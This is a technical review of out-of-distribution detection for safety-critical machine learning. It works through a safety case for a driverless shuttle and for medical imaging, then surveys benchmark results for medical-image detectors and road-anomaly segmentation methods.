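Suppose that a shuttle meets one relevant OOD input per 1,000 km, the detector misses 20% of them, and each miss has a 1% chance of injuring someone. In a million kilometres, the fleet has 1,000 encounters, 200 misses and two injuries. In general, with λ for encounters per million kilometres, m for the miss rate and h for the chance of harm per miss, the expected number of harms is

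λ × m × h.

Without the detector, there would be ten injuries per million kilometres, so it prevents eight if the fallback works every time. The company's acceptance criterion determines whether the remaining two are acceptable. If the criterion allows 0.1 injuries per million kilometres from this hazard, the miss rate can be at most 1%. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the risk in this way.

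### Claim 1: the company has identified the relevant inputs

The evidence would include a hazard analysis, accident records, recordings from the streets on the route, and lists of unusual pedestrians, such as people in costumes or under large umbrellas. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also recommends considering inputs well beyond the application's boundary if they could still occur. For example, a horse and rider might be outside the shuttle's planned use but still appear on its route. The developer should justify any decision that such inputs need no detection.

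This claim is the hardest to support, because a list can contain only what someone thought of or recorded. Hodge and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they write down. A specification that requires the model to detect "pedestrians" may leave open whether a child in a toy car counts as one.

The company also needs to know how often the shuttle encounters unfamiliar inputs, but it can't rely on the detector to count them. If the detector misses 20% of them, it will count 800 per million kilometres when there were 1,000. The company should therefore estimate the rate from a random sample of recordings that people have checked.

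### Claim 2: the detector flags them

For this claim, the company could test the detector on 300 independent examples of unfamiliar pedestrians. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would miss none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the detector misses none, the company can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%, above the company's target.

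The 300 examples need to be independent. If they are ten images from each of 30 encounters, and the detector treats all images of one person alike, the company has only 30 trials. Zero misses would then support an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate.

The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose people in animal costumes make up 5% of the shuttle's real encounters with unfamiliar pedestrians, but the test team didn't include any. If the detector misses them all, its real miss rate is at least 5%, even though the test seemed to show less than 1%.

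Hodge and colleagues give several reasons why a detector might miss such people. An unfamiliar object can share its texture or shape with a familiar one, so the detector may mistake someone crouching in a grey costume for an ordinary bin. Detectors are generally worse at catching inputs that closely resemble the training data than obviously strange ones. Mislabelled training data also makes them worse, in ways that are hard to predict. If the detector uses a foundation model, that model may have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar test objects, in which case the test results will overstate the detector's performance.

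The review also distinguishes detectors built into the main model from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model's. This makes it weaker evidence in a safety case, because one gap in what the model has learned could cause both a wrong answer and a failure to flag the input. A separate detector that relies on the model's internal features can have the same problem. The company should check how often the detector and the model fail together.

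### Claim 3: the flag comes in time

The shuttle's camera takes 30 images a second. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, the detector would raise 1.5 false alarms a second, or 5,400 an hour, so the shuttle has to combine flags over time instead of responding to each one.

Suppose the shuttle responds only to five flags in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, five false flags in a row would occur about once in 30 hours. But a strange shadow in one image is usually still there in the next. If each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the shuttle would respond to a false run about every eight seconds, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. The company should therefore measure false alarms on continuous recordings of ordinary driving, since separate images can't be used to measure how errors cluster.

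Waiting for five flags also uses up distance. Suppose an unfamiliar pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual ceiling for a minimal risk manoeuvre under EU rules, takes 24 metres. This leaves 16 metres, which the shuttle covers in about 1.1 seconds. If processing and the brakes' response take half a second, the detector has time to check about 19 images.

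If the detector has an 80% chance of flagging each image of this pedestrian, independently of the others, it will fail to produce five flags in a row within 19 images about 9% of the time. Emergency braking at 6 m/s² would leave time for 36 images and reduce the failure rate to less than 1%, but passengers might fall.

Nearly all of these pedestrians would eventually get five flags in a row, so a test that ignored timing would count them as caught. The company should count a late flag as a miss in its 300 trials.

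The evidence for this claim is the longest delay between an object coming into view and the shuttle starting to brake, measured on the shuttle's own computer under full load. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. More complex detectors tend to be slower, so the most accurate method in a paper may be too slow for a vehicle.

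### Claim 4: the response is safe

Uber's software in Tempe assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was. The shuttle should instead assume that an unfamiliar object may move into its path, slow down, and stop if necessary. The company can test this response by deliberately triggering flags in simulation and on a track, including false alarms with another vehicle close behind.

Stopping can also injure people. If the shuttle stops needlessly once every 100 km and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the fleet will cause one injury per million kilometres, ten times the company's allowance for missed inputs. A detector with fewer misses but many more false alarms could therefore make the shuttle more dangerous. Slowing gently at first, and stopping only if the flags continue, would reduce this risk.

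Many flags are correct but unnecessary, because an unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot that uses camera images to avoid collisions and was trained only in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but neural networks often become very uncertain in such cases. A shuttle that brakes for a newly painted shopfront has the same problem. Ideally, the detector would ignore parts of the scene that don't affect the driving task.

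The response may also need to vary with the cause. A dirty lens affects the whole image and calls for a slow, careful stop, while a single strange object may only require the shuttle to give way. The review similarly notes that a blurred road sign may need different handling from one the system has never seen.

The weakest point of this claim is that the fallback may depend on the input that has just become unreliable. If smoke blocks the camera's view, a shuttle that needs the camera to find a safe stopping place has no safe response. A second sensor, such as radar, would help if the same conditions don't affect it.

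An independent system can also catch errors that no detector of unfamiliar images would flag. In an example in the BSI document, software recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian but then discards the object because its speed seems implausible. The image may be ordinary. A braking system with its own sensing and processing reduces the danger.

### Claim 5: monitoring finds what was missed

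A company tends to save the fleet recordings that its detector flagged, but these won't help it find the inputs the detector missed. It needs another way to find those, such as checking every case where the radar detects a person-sized object and the camera model doesn't.

Two imperfect methods can be combined to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose that over 100,000 km the detector finds 80 unfamiliar pedestrians and the radar check finds 50. The detector also found 40 of the radar check's 50, so its miss rate is about 20%. The estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. Together the two methods found 90 different pedestrians, so both missed about ten.

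This estimate assumes that the methods fail independently. If both tend to miss small children, for example, the true total is higher than 100 and the detector is worse than it appears. Human reviewers could check the estimate against a random sample of ordinary recordings, though they would have to watch a lot of uneventful driving.

The company should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw or restrict the shuttle. In UL 4600's terms, the estimated miss rate could be a safety performance indicator, and a result of 20% would show that Claim 2 is false.

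Retraining on the missed inputs then changes the model, and perhaps the detector too. Separate detectors are often specific to one model, as Hodge and colleagues note, so the old 300 trials may be weak evidence for the new model and detector. The company would have to repeat the tests with new examples, since the old ones may now be in the training data.

Even if all five claims held, a detector with a 1% miss rate would still miss ten inputs per million kilometres. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards.

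### What changes when the fallback is a clinician

Makers of medical devices can build a similar argument under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. The maker identifies hazards, traces how each could lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It then reduces the risks, judges whether the remaining ones are acceptable, and keeps collecting information after release. The maker chooses the criteria for acceptable risk beforehand, because ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may weigh that risk against the medical benefit.

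The standard, like the EU's guidance for devices, ranks safe design above protective measures such as a detector. A maker should therefore first consider whether better training data or a narrower intended use would remove the problem.

AAMI 34971, from an American standards body for medical technology, is guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps that standard's process and adds questions and examples on topics such as poor or unrepresentative data, bias, users who trust a device too much, and systems that keep learning after release. These could help a maker draw up the list for Claim 1. Like the vehicle standards, it doesn't specify a maximum miss rate for detectors.

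Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans without a doctor, and a clinician reads any scan the detector flags. Timing is usually much easier than in a vehicle, since most patients can wait an hour or a day. A patient with a suspected stroke can't, so a device for emergencies still needs a time limit. The detector may have only one scan to judge, so it can't combine flags over time. Staff may be able to repeat a poor scan, as they do with rejected eye photographs, but a repeat won't help if the liver itself is unusual.

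Claim 4 changes the most, because the clinician can also make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and 1% are OOD. Of the OOD scans, the model gives a wrong result on 30% and the detector misses 20%. Clinicians are wrong about 10% of the OOD scans that reach them.

| | Wrong results from the model | Wrong results from clinicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
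| No detector | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Detector with a 20% miss rate | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Perfect detector | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Detector with a 20% miss rate; clinicians wrong on 5% | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this example, clinicians make more of the remaining errors than the model does. Halving their error rate would help as much as making the detector perfect, and adding a second reader for flagged scans might halve it sooner. The maker therefore needs evidence about clinicians reading flagged scans, which a study of ordinary scans can't provide.

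False alarms on medical scans use up clinicians' time rather than causing sudden stops, as they can in vehicles. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag 4,950 ordinary scans as well as 800 OOD ones. Reviewing all 5,750 at five minutes each would take about 480 hours a year. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a detector, and a clinician who expects nothing unusual may read the next flagged scan less carefully.

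The device should usually withhold its answer when it flags a scan. If the screen shows "no disease" beside a warning, that answer may sway the clinician, whose fallback reading would then no longer be an independent check. When the model was right, however, withholding the answer deprives the clinician of correct information, so the maker could compare both designs in a study with flagged scans.

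Monitoring depends on who sees the scans that the detector accepts. In a hospital where doctors read every scan, their disagreements with the model can reveal misses within days. An autonomous device has no such check, and a missed disease may go undiscovered for years. Its maker could pay experts to read a random sample of accepted scans, along with extra scans that scored just short of the flagging threshold.

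## Detection methods and their results on medical images

The safety argument for the driverless shuttle used an invented miss rate, but a real manufacturer has to choose a detector and measure its errors. Researchers have published dozens of detection methods, most of which build on how a neural network classifies an image. The network turns the image into a long list of numbers, called features, and then into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

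### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest detector uses the highest of these probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the detector flags the image if the largest p_k is below a threshold. This assumes that a model is less confident about unfamiliar images.

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits instead:

E(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

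where T, the temperature, is a setting that the manufacturer chooses. Low energy counts as familiar.

Suppose that two images give a three-class model the logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10). The top softmax probability is 0.936 for both, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out. With T = 1, the energy is −log Σ exp(z), which is about −4.07 for the first image and −14.07 for the second. A threshold of −10 would flag the first image and accept the second, whereas no threshold on the softmax probability could separate them. This difference is useful only if familiar images produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, which is not the case for some medical images.

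### Distances from the training images

Other detectors compare an image's features, f(x), with those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, the manufacturer first computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix S that describes how the features vary within classes. The distance of a new image from class c is

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the detector uses the smallest of these distances. The matrix makes a deviation count for less if the feature varies a lot anyway. For example, take two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 5 adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the distance in the first feature and 25 in the second.

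The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from f(x) to the features of the k-th closest training image. It suits a class made up of several distinct groups because it doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average.

### Reconstruction and disagreement

A reconstruction detector, such as the autoencoder in the pedestrian-braking safety case, scores an image by the error ‖x − g(x)‖², where g is a second model trained to reproduce familiar images. It can miss small abnormalities because the score adds up errors over the whole image. If the error is normally 0.01 per pixel but 0.1 in a lesion that covers 0.5% of the image, the average error rises only from 0.01 to 0.01045. This is one reason detectors for road scenes often score each pixel separately.

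An ensemble consists of several versions of the main model, and the detector measures how far they disagree. With M versions that outline an organ, the score is

D = 1 − (average of S(A_i, A_j) over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs),

where S measures the agreement between outlines A_i and A_j. MD Anderson's liver model has five versions and therefore ten pairs. A cheaper variant, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model repeatedly with random parts switched off. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports that this variant completely separated familiar prostate MRI scans from OOD ones.

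| Method | Needed before use | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | The finished model | Almost none |
| Energy score | The finished model and a value for T | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the labelled training images | One distance per class |
| Nearest neighbour | Stored features of the training images | A search through the stored features |
| Reconstruction error | A second model trained on familiar images | Running the second model |
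| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained versions of the model | Running every version |

All six methods also need a threshold. Familiar images are enough to set it for a chosen false-alarm rate, but measuring the miss rate requires examples of OOD images.

### A benchmark of 24 methods

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), the broadest medical comparison, tested 24 methods that do not require retraining the main model. It used three benchmarks built from 14 datasets, with a separate classifier for each benchmark.

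The histology classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue in small crops of stained tissue. The covariate-shifted images come from other imaging devices. The near-OOD images show other cancer types. Some are from dogs, and many also differ in scanner or stain. The far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells from other medical applications, prepared with different stains.

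A second classifier identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder removal. The covariate shift is smoke from cauterised tissue. The near-OOD videos show bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs, and gallbladder removal with other instruments. The far-OOD images show bowel polyps and cataract operations.

The third classifier uses T1-weighted brain MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The researchers held back all scans from one scanner model, the Siemens Vision, and used them as covariate-shifted inputs, along with T2-weighted scans, a different type of MRI. The near-OOD inputs are scans of brains with stroke damage, scans of brains with large tumours, and CT scans of the original participants. The far-OOD inputs are MRI scans of hearts and abdomens.

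The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the datasets in each group. MDSEns, which performed best overall, has its own column because it had an unusual advantage.

| Unfamiliar images | MDSEns | Best other method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histology, covariate shift | 99.2 | 60.3 | 48.2 |
| Histology, near OOD | 91.8 | 65.8 | 51.5 |
| Histology, far OOD | 100 | 92.4 | 56.4 |
| Surgery, covariate shift | 65.1 | 72.4 | 29.2 |
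| Surgery, near OOD | 97.1 | 81.1 | 38.0 |
| Surgery, far OOD | 98.5 | 71.8 | 22.7 |
| Brain scans, covariate shift | 100 | 98.8 | 33.9 |
| Brain scans, near OOD | 99.5 | 98.4 | 26.1 |
| Brain scans, far OOD | 100 | 100 | 23.7 |

MDSEns computes Mahalanobis distances at several depths of the network and takes their weighted sum. Gutbrod and colleagues fitted the weights to held-out images from the same OOD collections they used for testing. A manufacturer could do this for a scanner it already knows about, but not for kinds of input it did not foresee.

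Even with this help, MDSEns did poorly on some subtle changes. Images of two of the other cancer types came from the same institution as the familiar images, with the same scanner and stain, so only the disease differed. MDSEns had an AUROC of 71.5% and 73.8% on these, compared with about 99% or more on the other near-OOD histology sets. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that MDSEns depends heavily on differences in how the images were made. It also scored 45.7% on medium smoke, worse than chance. The classifier had learned to concentrate on the instruments, and the smoke often drifted through other parts of the picture.

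### Why confidence failed

Many of the worst results are well below 50%, which means that the detector usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. The robotic surgery videos show how this happens. The classifier's average softmax probability was 79% when it labelled a familiar frame as a grasper (a kind of surgical forceps), but 94% when it gave the same label to a frame from the robotic operations. It had apparently learned to label any instrument as a grasper if it clearly belonged to no other class.

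The energy score did even worse than softmax on these videos, with an AUROC of 14.4% against 34.6%. Unlike softmax, it separates (4, 1, 0) from (14, 11, 10) by treating larger logits as a sign of a familiar input, but here the unfamiliar frames had the larger logits.

Methods that use the model's outputs tend to do best on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, but methods that use only features did better on medical images in all three domains. On brain scans, feature-only methods averaged an AUROC of 92%, compared with 52% for output-based methods. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features more compact, but they leave the cause open. ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features lie in directions where the training images hardly vary, came closest to doing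 well on both kinds of images. It averaged 80.7% on the near-OOD medical sets and 72.1% on ImageNet.

### Newer results from 2026

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tried to keep the strength of MDSEns without its need for OOD examples. Their method, PRISM, works in four steps:

1. It averages the features at each of several depths into one list per depth and scales every list to the same length.
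2. It joins the lists together.
3. It finds the 512 directions in which the joined features of familiar images vary most.
4. It multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared size of whatever lies outside them.

PRISM averaged 94.9% AUROC on the OpenMIBOOD images, compared with 85.4% for the next best method that used no OOD examples. MDSEns scored highest, at 98.4%, but fell to 54.4% on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues attributed this drop to the weights given to different network layers. Shallow layers received most of the weight for some medical shifts and deep layers for photographs, and weights fitted to one kind of OOD image often worked poorly for another.

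This looks like progress. In a speed test on ImageNet, the method added less than 1% to the computing time for batches of 16 or more images. However, the average mixes near OOD with much easier images, so it isn't comparable with the near-OOD rows above. PRISM's evaluation also concentrates on unseen classes, and its 21 listed OOD datasets include neither the surgical smoke nor the withheld MRI scanner.

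Large models trained on medical images and text have not solved the hard cases either. Rai et al. (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested two such models on OpenMIBOOD's histology and brain data. Their method scored an AUROC of at least 97% on far-OOD histology and on all the brain scans, but on near-OOD histology it scored 54.6% with one model and 36.4% with the other.

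The liver study at MD Anderson is the strongest clinical evidence of 2026 because it tested detectors on real failures in routine scans. In the hospital's own test set, the surface-based ensemble score caught all 13 failures. Bennett and colleagues also tried methods that need less computation. Softmax probability caught seven of the 13 and wrongly flagged 20% of the good outlines, while the energy score caught four and wrongly flagged 15%. The energy score caught none of the five failures in scans from other institutions.

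Measuring agreement by comparing the volumes of the five outlines caught 11 of the 13 failures, with almost twice as many false alarms as comparing their surfaces to within 2 mm. A wrongly drawn edge can be serious for a surgeon but barely change the overlap in volume. The hospital already ran all five versions for every scan, so the detector added little computing. Setting its threshold took more effort because a radiologist had to review 400 other scans, which contained 52 failures. An update to the model could require another such review.

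### Ink that detectors overlook

Testing a detector on one kind of artefact may tell a manufacturer little about how well it detects a very similar kind. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained them. Most detectors were better at catching artefacts similar in colour to a lesion. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

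To check that colour was the cause, the researchers recoloured the charts in the same photographs, and the effect remained. They also added small squares to chest X-rays given to classifiers that look for an enlarged heart. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect.

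The covariance matrix probably explains this. Colour changes tended to fall along directions in which the features of familiar images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions. Consistent with this, when the colour was unlike a lesion's, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for output-based methods. The best feature-based methods still exceeded 95% AUROC on colour charts of either kind.

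Ink in dissimilar colours was much harder to detect, and none of the 40 methods exceeded 75% AUROC on it in the main experiment, even with each method's best settings. Missing this ink matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 on images with purple ink. Anthony and colleagues reduced the gap for several methods by removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features, but this requires knowing which variation to remove.

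Ordinary software can usually detect a new scanner from the image file's metadata, as in the chest X-ray example under the EU AI Act. Detectors that analyse the image itself are needed most for changes that the metadata does not record, such as ink on the skin. The ink results suggest that these detectors are often weak on such changes.

### Work by FDA scientists

FDA scientists have measured some detectors' error rates. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) applied statistical process control, which factories use to spot faulty batches. They computed how similar each image's features were to the average of the training images, and flagged the image if its similarity was more than three standard deviations from normal. The paper is research and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

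One detector, trained on labelled examples of horizontal and non-horizontal CT slices, was tested on finding slices taken from the front or side among horizontal ones. It missed 2% of the front and side views and falsely flagged 15% of the horizontal slices. An autoencoder trained without such labels missed almost 99% of the front and side views, although in another test the same kind of network caught 92% of the images that were not chest X-rays.

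The abstract gives an accuracy of 99.5% for that chest X-ray test, but the results table gives 95%, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99.1%. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can't be lower than both. The miss rate seems to have been about 2% and the false-alarm rate about 1%. Recognising children's X-rays among adult ones was harder, with a miss rate of 10.6% and a false-alarm rate of 10.9%. Some of the children were nearly 18, and their X-rays looked much like adults'.

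Zamzmi and colleagues also looked for drift, using a running total called CUSUM. If x_i is the average similarity score on day i and μ₀ is its normal value, the total for a downward change is

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + μ₀ − k − x_i),

with an alarm when S_i exceeds h. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that the daily score settles 1.5σ below normal. A chart with limits at 3σ would never raise an alarm, but the running total grows by 1σ a day and passes 4σ on the fifth day. In a simulated clinic with 100 CT images a day, the share of OOD images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The ordinary chart took about a week, then returned to normal as if nothing had changed.

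### What a clinic would see

Converting the benchmark results into clinic workloads requires knowing what FPR95 measures. Gutbrod and colleagues define it as the error rate when the detector handles 95% of familiar images correctly. But their published values are multiples of 1/251, 1/427 and 1/181, and the three domains have 251, 427 and 181 familiar test images. The values must therefore be false-alarm rates, meaning the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector misses 5% of unfamiliar ones.

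Suppose that a clinic reads 10,000 images a year and that 100 of them are OOD in the way the table describes.

| Unfamiliar input | Detector | Missed, of 100 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other image types sent to a chest X-ray model | Zamzmi and colleagues | 2 | 89 | 52% |
| Children's chest X-rays | Zamzmi and colleagues | 11 | 1,079 | 8% |
| New MRI scanner | ViM | 5 | 1,094 | 8% |
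| New histology scanner | MDSEns | 5 | 217 | 30% |
| New histology scanner | ViM | 5 | 8,677 | 1% |
| Different cancer, same laboratory and scanner | MDSEns | 5 | 8,322 | 1% |

About 1,100 false alarms a year is four or five per working day, which a radiology department could probably handle. With more than 8,000, staff would be rechecking nearly everything, which would make the detector useless.

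MDSEns detected every scan from the new MRI scanner and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 181 familiar scans, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, or about 160 false alarms a year. PRISM's average FPR95 on the medical images was 21%. Under the paper's threshold rule, this would mean 21 misses and 495 false alarms. If the researchers calculated FPR95 as OpenMIBOOD does, it would mean five misses and about 2,090 false alarms.

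At the liver detector's measured rates, a hospital with 10,000 scans a year would recheck roughly 1,500 of them to find about 325 bad outlines.

### Easy contrasts and clinical ones

The best results in this field often come from the easiest tests. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification (2026)* reports 99% accuracy in separating 50 brain MRI images from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. The paper calls the benchmark limited and notes that it contains no brain CT scans or damaged MRI slices. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* points out that chest X-rays and pictures of the outside of the eye can end up in a retinal screening system. Filters of this kind are useful for catching such images, but they do not identify unusual retinas.

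High precision can also be misleading. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports that its detector caught 91.9% of OOD pathology slides at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten flagged slides were actually OOD. Precision would be far lower in a laboratory where OOD slides are rare.

OpenMIBOOD is much closer to clinical practice because it includes new scanners, surgical smoke and unseen diseases. *CURE-OOD (2026)*, a benchmark for models that predict cancer survival from CT scans, also uses a realistic shift. It divides scans by settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current.

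The evidence is weakest for rare disease. In most tests, the images of unfamiliar disease come from a different collection than the familiar images, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in hospital or image processing. For example, the brains with strokes and tumours were not scanned for the project that supplied the Alzheimer's images, and the children's X-rays came from a separate dataset. The two histology sets that kept the laboratory, scanner and stain the same are the fairest test of whether a detector responds to a new disease. On those sets, even MDSEns would have flagged more than 80% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

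Manufacturers could run the same kind of test on their own devices, using familiar and rare cases from the same hospitals and machines. They would also need to know which missed cases cause harm. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) proposes weighting each OOD image by how much the main model's performance drops on it. This would penalize a detector only slightly for accepting an unusual scan on which the model outlines the liver correctly, and much more if the model leaves out half of it.

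## Detection results on driving scenes

Detectors for medical images usually give one score to a whole scan. A single score works poorly for driving scenes because a mattress in the lane may hardly change it when the rest of the street looks familiar. A detector in a vehicle has to locate the mattress, many times a second, so that the software can brake or steer around it. Researchers call this task anomaly segmentation. Vehicles often carry cameras, lidar and radar, but most published tests use only camera images.

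### Scoring pixels and objects

Most of these detectors build on a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or vegetation. The usual list of 19 classes comes from Cityscapes, a collection of about 5,000 labelled images of European streets. An unknown object is anything on or near the road that belongs to none of these classes. Pixel-level detectors score each pixel separately, with formulas much like those for medical images. Mask-level detectors divide the image into regions and then score each region.

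In this field, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when a detector flags 95% of the pixels of unknown objects. The false-alarm rates below are measured this way unless stated otherwise.

The other common measure is average precision (AP). The tester loosens the threshold step by step and computes

AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) P_n,

where R_n is the share of unknown pixels flagged at step n, and P_n is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. A random ranking gets an AP about equal to the share of unknown pixels in the test set. That share varies a lot. Figures in Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, imply about 14% of scored pixels in one popular test set and 0.3% in another, so AP values from different sets aren't comparable.

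Both measures favour large objects. If an image contains a sofa of 10,000 pixels and a brick of 100, a detector can miss the brick completely and still catch 99% of the unknown pixels. Object-level scoring, which *OoDDINO* (2025) uses alongside the pixel measures, joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and checks how well each region overlaps a real object. A common summary is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

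where TP counts the objects found, FP the flagged regions that match no object, and FN the objects missed. With the sofa found and the brick missed, F1 is only 67%.

### From Fishyscapes to BRAVO

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) provided two test sets that researchers still use. One has 1,000 Cityscapes scenes with synthetic objects inserted. The other, Lost & Found, has 275 real photographs of small obstacles on the road. Inserted objects may make a test too easy, since a detector can respond to traces of the editing.

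*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) used only real images. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has 100 images from the web, with unknown objects anywhere in the scene. Its RoadObstacle21 set has 327 images, and only the drivable area is scored. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists the RoadObstacle21 images as daytime, clear-weather recordings from Germany and Switzerland.

The 2024 BRAVO Challenge added difficult conditions. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes six subsets, including real fog, snow and night scenes and Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops or lens flare. The challenge drew nearly 100 submissions. The winner added one simple layer to DINOv2, a foundation model for images, and had a false-alarm rate of 12.9% on unknown objects. A larger version with a more complex final stage reduced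 this to 4.5%, but its confidence on familiar objects was much less reliable.

Across the submissions, performance on unknown objects (semantic novelty) had almost no correlation with performance on familiar objects in difficult conditions (covariate shift), at −0.05. A manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence for each.

BRAVO also uses FPR95 as a miss rate for ordinary errors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled pixels, the winner also accepted 38.8% of the wrongly labelled ones. This figure is easy to confuse with the 12.9%.

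### Leading results of 2025 and 2026

Two methods from 2026 rank at or near the top of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) combines several foundation models, while *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) trains a single network to detect objects in the wrong place. Newer test sets are much harder. Laskar and colleagues' ISSU includes 980 still images of cluttered Indian roads, and *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) has 3,759 lidar test frames with synchronised camera images.

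| Test set | Size | Method | AP | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 images | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 images | SAFe | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 images | SAFe | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 images | LARAD | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| ISSU, whole scene | 980 images | SAFe, trained on European streets | 32.1% | 16.9% |
| DriveOSS | 3,759 frames | LIDO, a lidar method | 4.4% | 32.7% |

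How often a car would brake needlessly at a false-alarm rate of 0.04% depends on how the wrongly flagged pixels are grouped. Suppose each image has two million pixels and road covers 39% of them, roughly the share in RoadObstacle21. The detector then wrongly flags about 310 pixels per image on average. These could form a patch 18 pixels square in every image, which the software might learn to ignore, or a patch 177 pixels square in one image out of a hundred, which could stop the car.

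Object-level results are also far lower. When Delić and colleagues required SAFe to outline each unknown object separately, its AP was 41.7% on RoadObstacle21 and 17.7% on RoadAnomaly21, still better than the competing methods they list. Part of the drop comes from strict rules about outlines, but precise outlines matter less for driving than detecting that something is there. When the rule required only half the area to overlap, AP rose to 66.7% and 26.3%.

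### Foundation models and word prompts

SAFe first uses features from the foundation model DINOv3 to measure how likely each part of the image is under each known class. A second foundation model, SAM3, outlines objects, and SAFe averages the scores within each outline. SAM3 then searches the image for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and SAFe resets every matching region to the lowest score in the image.

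This last step removes false alarms such as a drawing on the road surface, but it can also remove a real obstacle if SAM3 misclassifies it as road. On Lost & Found validation images, the two SAM3 steps together raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 11.0%.

Other detectors use vision-language models, which relate images to text. VL4AD, which compares parts of the image with written concepts, had an AP of 78.7% on RoadObstacle21. Delić and colleagues criticise its dependence on a hand-written list of concepts. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.9% on RoadAnomaly21 without retraining the segmentation model. The method's AP on Lost & Found rose to 75.0% with prompts for unfamiliar objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*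 (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 percentage points on RoadAnomaly21 over an earlier detector, Mask2Anomaly.

Such prompts are useful for objects that an engineer can name, but their benefit for objects that nobody thought of is harder to measure.

### Speed on vehicle hardware

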